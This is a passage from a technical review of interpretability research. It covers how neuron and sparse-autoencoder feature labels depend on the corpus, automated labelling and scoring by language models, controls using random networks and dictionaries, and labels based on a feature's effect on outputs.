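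The two accounts can be combined. If coordinate 221 responds to both song questions and dated events, and each corpus contains only one of these, each corpus's list of top-scoring sentences will show a clear pattern. One way to test this is to pool the corpora and see where the song questions rank. If they score well above almost all ordinary sentences from every source, it is reasonable to say that the coordinate responds to songs. If they fall in the middle of the Wikipedia sentences, they topped the Quora list only because the other Quora questions scored lower, and it would be wrong to call the coordinate polysemantic.

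Makelov and colleagues' explanation also has to account for the random directions, which produced themes just as often as neurons did. A random direction mixes every concept in the space to some degree, so almost all directions are polysemantic in a loose sense. That may be true, but it is no reason to think the problem lies with individual neurons.

Researchers often attribute polysemanticity to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose two concepts have strengths a and b, which are never negative and are rarely both above zero. A network could store a − b in a single number, with a positive value indicating the first concept and a negative value the second. Shi and colleagues note that as the two concepts become rarer, a ReLU can recover both strengths almost perfectly from that number, while the best linear method recovers only half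 the variation in each.

A coordinate can be polysemantic without superposition. If a network stores two concepts, a and b, in two coordinates as (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, both coordinates respond to both concepts, but the concepts' directions are at right angles and so don't overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the concepts' directions overlap rather than by what single neurons respond to. The axes of a vector like BERT's output are largely arbitrary, so we should expect its coordinates to mix concepts with or without superposition.

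Shi and colleagues also point out that corpus-dependent labels could explain some of the observations behind the superposition hypothesis. A neuron that appears to have two unrelated themes may be shared by two concepts, or the researcher may have seen its top examples from two different corpora. Evidence that does not rely on reading examples avoids this ambiguity. For example, the SoLU models performed worse when their design discouraged spreading concepts thinly across neurons, and recovered when the normalization step allowed it again. Elhage and colleagues regard this as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

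### Other "interpretability illusions"

Later papers also use the phrase "interpretability illusion" for other problems. Makelov and colleagues apply it to interventions in which changing a model's activations along a direction can alter its answer as if a concept had changed, even though the change works through a normally inactive pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label, partly because the definition would also classify as illusory a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, use the phrase in a sense closer to that of the 2021 paper. They found that simplified versions of a model can match it on familiar kinds of data but diverge from it on new ones.

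### Measuring the effect of the text

The 2021 paper advises researchers to test their interpretations on several datasets. This can show that a label fails, but it is hard to tell why, because datasets differ in topic, length, grammar and many other ways. A change in the top ten sentences may also be partly due to which sentences happened to be in each sample.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) addresses both difficulties for the MLP neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for writing code. Wilam starts from 188 concepts, each an element of Python such as the `for` loop or the function `len`, and looks for the neurons that respond to them. A program generates the prompts. It chooses the variable names, length, nesting and neighbouring code of each prompt at the rates found in a large collection of public Python files, and records these choices.

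For each element, one set of prompts uses it in its normal role, and a second set has the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. Wilam averages a neuron's activation over each set, takes the difference, and divides it by that neuron's usual variation on ordinary code. The results for all 147,456 neurons form a profile of the element.

Wilam generated all the prompts twice. The two profiles for an element were nearly the same, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The small distance between them serves as a unit of noise. Changing the proportions of the prompts' recorded features moved the profile by a median of 2.3 units, and by less than one unit for only 4 of the 188 elements. So even for MLP neurons, the reading changes with the mix of text by more than repeated sampling would explain.

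The figure of 2.3 probably overstates the contrast. Both sets of prompts used the same eight basic code structures for each element and differed only in the surroundings, so new structures would have added noise. The shift was also modest in absolute terms, with a median similarity of about 0.91 between the old and new profiles. It was much milder than a change from song questions to dated events, but all the prompts were short pieces of Python, while the 2021 corpora ranged from Quora questions to novels.

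Because the program records the features of every prompt, researchers can also look for the cause of a shift. Wilam found that for some statements the two sets of prompts differed in the neighbouring code as well as in the role of the word. Correcting this moved the profile for `with` by 5.5 units, and the lists of neurons that stood out before and after the correction overlapped by 77%. The profile for `for` moved by about 3 units, but its list of neurons stayed essentially the same. Someone who only compared two corpora might have noticed that the reading for `with` was unstable without finding out why.

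The study also tested whether the model uses the neurons it found. For 16 elements whose grammar largely fixes the next token, Wilam switched off the 5% of neurons with the strongest response. The probability of the correct token was then typically about a third lower than after switching off random sets of neurons of the same size (calculated here from the median increase in the model's loss). The effect went in this direction for 14 of the 16 elements, but it was larger than the effect of every one of 320 random sets for only 8. Because the test compared neurons with other neurons and not with random directions, it does not show that neurons are better units than mixtures of them.

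These results come from one model and one programming language, and they do not provide labels for individual neurons. The neurons that respond most to the `for` loop also tend to respond strongly to many other Python elements, and they may respond to things the prompts never included, so calling one of them a "`for` neuron" would go beyond what Wilam measured.

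## How the finding bears on learned features and automatic labels

Many researchers now study directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned from a model's activations, rather than coordinates or MLP neurons. They use language models to write the labels. A learned direction is more likely to be meaningful than a random one, but its label is still usually based on examples from a corpus, and on some automatic tests random controls score nearly as well as fully trained systems.

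### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They wanted units that each respond to one concept, because many of the neurons responded to several. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

For each token, the MLP produces a vector x of 512 activations. The autoencoder rewrites it as

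x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆(x)d₄₀₉₆

Here b is a fixed vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i, which the autoencoder calculates as

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The vector eᵢ is another learned direction, and the number cᵢ sets a threshold. So each latent has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so only a few latents are active on any one token.

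Every corpus has a top ten for a BERT coordinate, but a latent can stay at zero throughout a corpus because of its threshold. When it does, the researcher at least has a sign that the latent's concept may be absent from that corpus.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

Autoencoders often have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that a language model could label 1.5 million latents for about $1,300. EleutherAI gives the model passages in which the activating words are marked, such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and asks what the passages have in common.

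To score the label, a language model is given the label and makes predictions about other passages. In *detection*, it predicts which passages activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some words marked and predicts whether those words activate the latent. In *simulation*, an older method that takes more compute, it predicts the latent's activation on every token.

A good label is neither too broad nor too narrow. Suppose a latent responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would predict many activations that don't occur, while "stop after don't" would miss the activations after "won't".

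### Where the corpus comes in

The autoencoder's training text affects which concepts get a latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They found almost exclusively the most common features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. A concept that is rare in the training text may therefore get no latent of its own.

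Two autoencoders can differ even when they are trained on the same corpus. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values and found that just 30% of the features were shared in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents.

EleutherAI found that a labelling model produces narrow labels when it sees only top-activating examples, and better ones when it sees examples from the whole range of activations. But these examples usually still come from one dataset. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists the source text for 16 studies, and only two entries name more than one dataset.

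Researchers usually score a label on more passages from the same corpus. This can expose a label that fits only the examples used to write it, but the label "questions about the meaning of songs" for coordinate 221 might have passed such a test on new Quora questions. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measures how much a label varies when researchers resample the dataset. This is a useful check on sampling noise, but resampling Quora can't show whether a label also fits Wikipedia text.

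### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues concluded that a latent they call A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script, which is also used for Farsi and Urdu. They tested this in several ways, and the label is one of the best supported in this literature.

To check what activates the latent, they scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic characters in known blocks, so the test didn't depend on anyone's impression of a list. Arabic tokens made up 81% of those that activated the latent, more than 600 times their 0.13% share of all tokens (calculated here). The team also checked weak activations, which the annotators of the SoLU models had mostly not read. Arabic's share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% at high activations.

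Another test was whether the latent responds to Arabic whenever it appears. Over 40 million tokens, its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the script test. Some of the gaps were at the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and another latent responded in exactly those places.

A latent could match a pattern in the text that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers removed the latent's contribution from the MLP's activations, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. This was new evidence for the label because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on their effects on the output.

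They then trained a second transformer and autoencoder from different random starting values. The closest latent in the second model had a correlation of 0.91 with the original latent, so the original was not an accident of one training run. However, both models learned from the Pile, so the match could reflect a regularity of that dataset. The result also covers only one chosen latent, so it doesn't conflict with Paulo and Belrose's much lower figure for a whole autoencoder.

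None of these tests compared the Pile with a separate corpus, although Bricken and colleagues say that a description should make sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including unusual examples written to test it. The Pile mixes many sources, so a misleading theme is less likely than with Quora questions alone. But if a researcher had only an English corpus, every passage that activated the latent would come from the 19% of activating tokens that are not Arabic, and any label based on those passages would be wrong. The researcher could notice the problem only by knowing that the latent activates much more strongly on other text.

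The team acknowledges choosing features that were easy to analyse. Arabic script has a precise definition, as do the DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 strings they also studied. They note that a similar test for text about fantasy games would be hard to write.

### Labels on unfamiliar text

A label that describes a meaning can fail when the script or language changes. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet, so a sentence can change script without changing its wording. Karne selected Gemma-3-27B latents whose published labels described a meaning and that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase.

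These latents missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, since Karne had selected latents that worked in English and Russian. The comparison between Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, and there the latents missed Cyrillic sentences up to 1.35 times as often as Latin ones. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that responded earlier counted as a miss. Still, readers could not tell from the labels that they worked less well in Serbian.

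A label can also overstate what a latent represents because of the corpus its examples came from. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a latent whose top examples look like steps in solving a problem. But it turned out to respond to technical and geometric vocabulary, and was just as active on a description of a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle.

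No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2021 annotation experiment on latents, with blinded readers labelling the same latents on several corpora and counting the different themes. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest. They relabel the 200 latents that differ most in frequency between datasets, because some of the existing labels are bad, but their aim is to describe how the datasets differ, not to test how stable the labels are.

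### Random networks

If a high-scoring label shows what a model has learned, labels for an untrained model should score much worse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They trained autoencoders on ordinary trained models and on three kinds of random ones. The first had all its parameters replaced with random numbers, the second kept only its trained input and output token vectors and had the rest randomized, and the third was Pythia before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for each token every time it occurred, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

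A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. A random network probably scores this well because it still gives each token the same starting vector, and its random layers preserve much of that regularity. An autoencoder can then find a latent for a particular word.

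The labels can make such latents sound more sophisticated than they are. In one random network, a latent responded to the letters "Stark". Its top examples mentioned an orchestra in Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark, but the language model labeled the latent as responding to nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

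There were exceptions. Random versions of the smaller Pythia models got relatively low scores, and Heap and colleagues note that Bricken's team had distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones by their scores. In earlier work on models that play chess, autoencoders also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models that the label scores did not reflect. They measured whether each latent's strongest activations came from one token or were spread over many. In the trained models, but not the random ones, the activations became more spread out in later layers, as you would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. The researchers claim only that a high average label score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from training, not that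 they learn nothing from it.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model trained and restricted the autoencoder instead. Most of their results come from Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. They tried three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's decoder direction stays at its random starting value.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
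- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so training can change only how strong a match each latent needs and what it adds to the reconstruction.

The soft-frozen version did almost as well as a fully trained autoencoder. It scored 0.79 for reconstruction, against 0.85 for the trained one, and 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of its labels, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying a concept such as sentiment from a single latent. On editing facts, such as changing the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city, it scored 0.73 against 0.72.

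"Soft-frozen" latents still have considerable room to learn. A cosine of 0.8 with its original direction allows a latent to turn by 37 degrees, after which it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to the original. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 (all figures calculated for this report). A soft-frozen latent could therefore align far better with a real concept than a random direction would.

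The stricter versions did worse on most measures. Reconstruction fell to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. For editing facts, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder scored 0.63. But the frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder at identifying concepts from a single latent, with both scoring 0.70 at one setting. With so many latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

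The frozen encoder is the most relevant case for labels, because the encoder determines which text activates a latent. In that version, only about 30% of latents had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. The other two versions still learn what activates each latent, so their high label scores do not show that random activation patterns are easy to label. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

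### How these controls differ from the one in 2021

All three studies ask whether something random can pass a test that is supposed to detect meaning. But they make different things random:

| Study | What is random | What training still shapes | Who judges the labels or themes | Compares corpora? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 BERT study | The direction | BERT | Two people | Yes |
| Heap and colleagues | The transformer, wholly or in part | The autoencoder | A language model | No |
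| Korznikov and colleagues | The encoder or decoder directions | The transformer and the rest of the autoencoder | A language model | No |

Heap and colleagues tested whether a model has to be trained for its latents to be given labels. In a random network, the label "small" for a latent that responds to that word may be accurate on any English corpus, but it is not evidence of what a trained model has learned. This problem differs from the one with coordinate 221, whose label no longer fit when the corpus changed.

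The scoring is also stricter than in 2021, because a label has to predict new examples, including those with weak activations, and not just fit a few of the top ten sentences. This may be why random directions did as well as coordinates in BERT while the frozen encoder did much worse than a trained one, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Features of the data or of the model

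Apollo Research's LessWrong post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods such as sparse autoencoders are likely to find features of the activations (patterns that help describe them statistically) rather than the features the model uses in its computations. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve in the training data. The curve will appear in the model's activations even if the model treats x and y as independent. A researcher could find it there and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

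An autoencoder can also learn units that differ from the ones the model uses. For example, a model's activations might represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, while its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two latents active for each object. But the penalty favours fewer active latents, so the autoencoder will instead learn one latent for each of the four combinations.

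One commenter on the post suggested intervening on a feature, checking whether the output changes as expected, and comparing the result with good controls. If the output doesn't change as expected, the feature may be a pattern that the model doesn't use. Intervening would help with the curve, and Bricken and colleagues did this when they removed the Arabic latent.

Intervention is less helpful with the coloured shapes. Removing the "red square" latent would take away both redness and squareness, so the output would change as the label predicts, even though the model has no separate use for red squares. In another exchange under the post, a defender of the method argued that it would still be valuable to know that the model represents "red" and "square", even if it combines them differently. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what information a model has, but the difference matters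 to anyone studying how the model computes its answer.

Korznikov and colleagues' results support the call for controls. Their soft-frozen autoencoder edited facts as well as the trained one did, so successful editing alone does not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own units. An intervention can also show that a promising feature has little effect. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of translation features in Gemma models, 22 features passed a strict discovery test, but only one had robust causal effects.

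### Labels based on outputs

Researchers can also base a label on what a feature does to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. VocabProj multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens show what the feature promotes. TokenChange sets the feature to a high activation on 32 short prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns either method's list of tokens into a label.

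The words a feature promotes can add information that its activating examples don't show. One feature was active mainly in text about competition in business and finance, but it promoted words about war. Together these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The team tested labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and a judge used the label to tell that text apart from two sets made with other features. Labels from top examples did better on the input test, and labels from outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins. For MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of the labels from top examples passed the input test, compared with 71% and 74% for the two output-based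 methods, VocabProj and TokenChange. Combining methods usually gave the best results. For Gemma-2, it improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%.

VocabProj uses no corpus of examples, so a narrow corpus can't distort its list of tokens. TokenChange uses only a few prompts. These methods also help with "dead" latents, which never activate on the researchers' dataset and so have no top examples to read. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels and tokens to write new prompts, and activated 62% of the dead latents they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. A latent can therefore seem dead only because the dataset lacks the text that would activate it. However, most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and a single token, so they don't show that these latents play any part in ordinary writing.

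Output-based labels can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, so they may miss a feature that tracks a word's position in a sentence. VocabProj is also less accurate in early layers. A list of promoted tokens gives little information about when a feature becomes active, so a researcher who wants to use the feature as a detector still has to test it on the kinds of text where it will be used.
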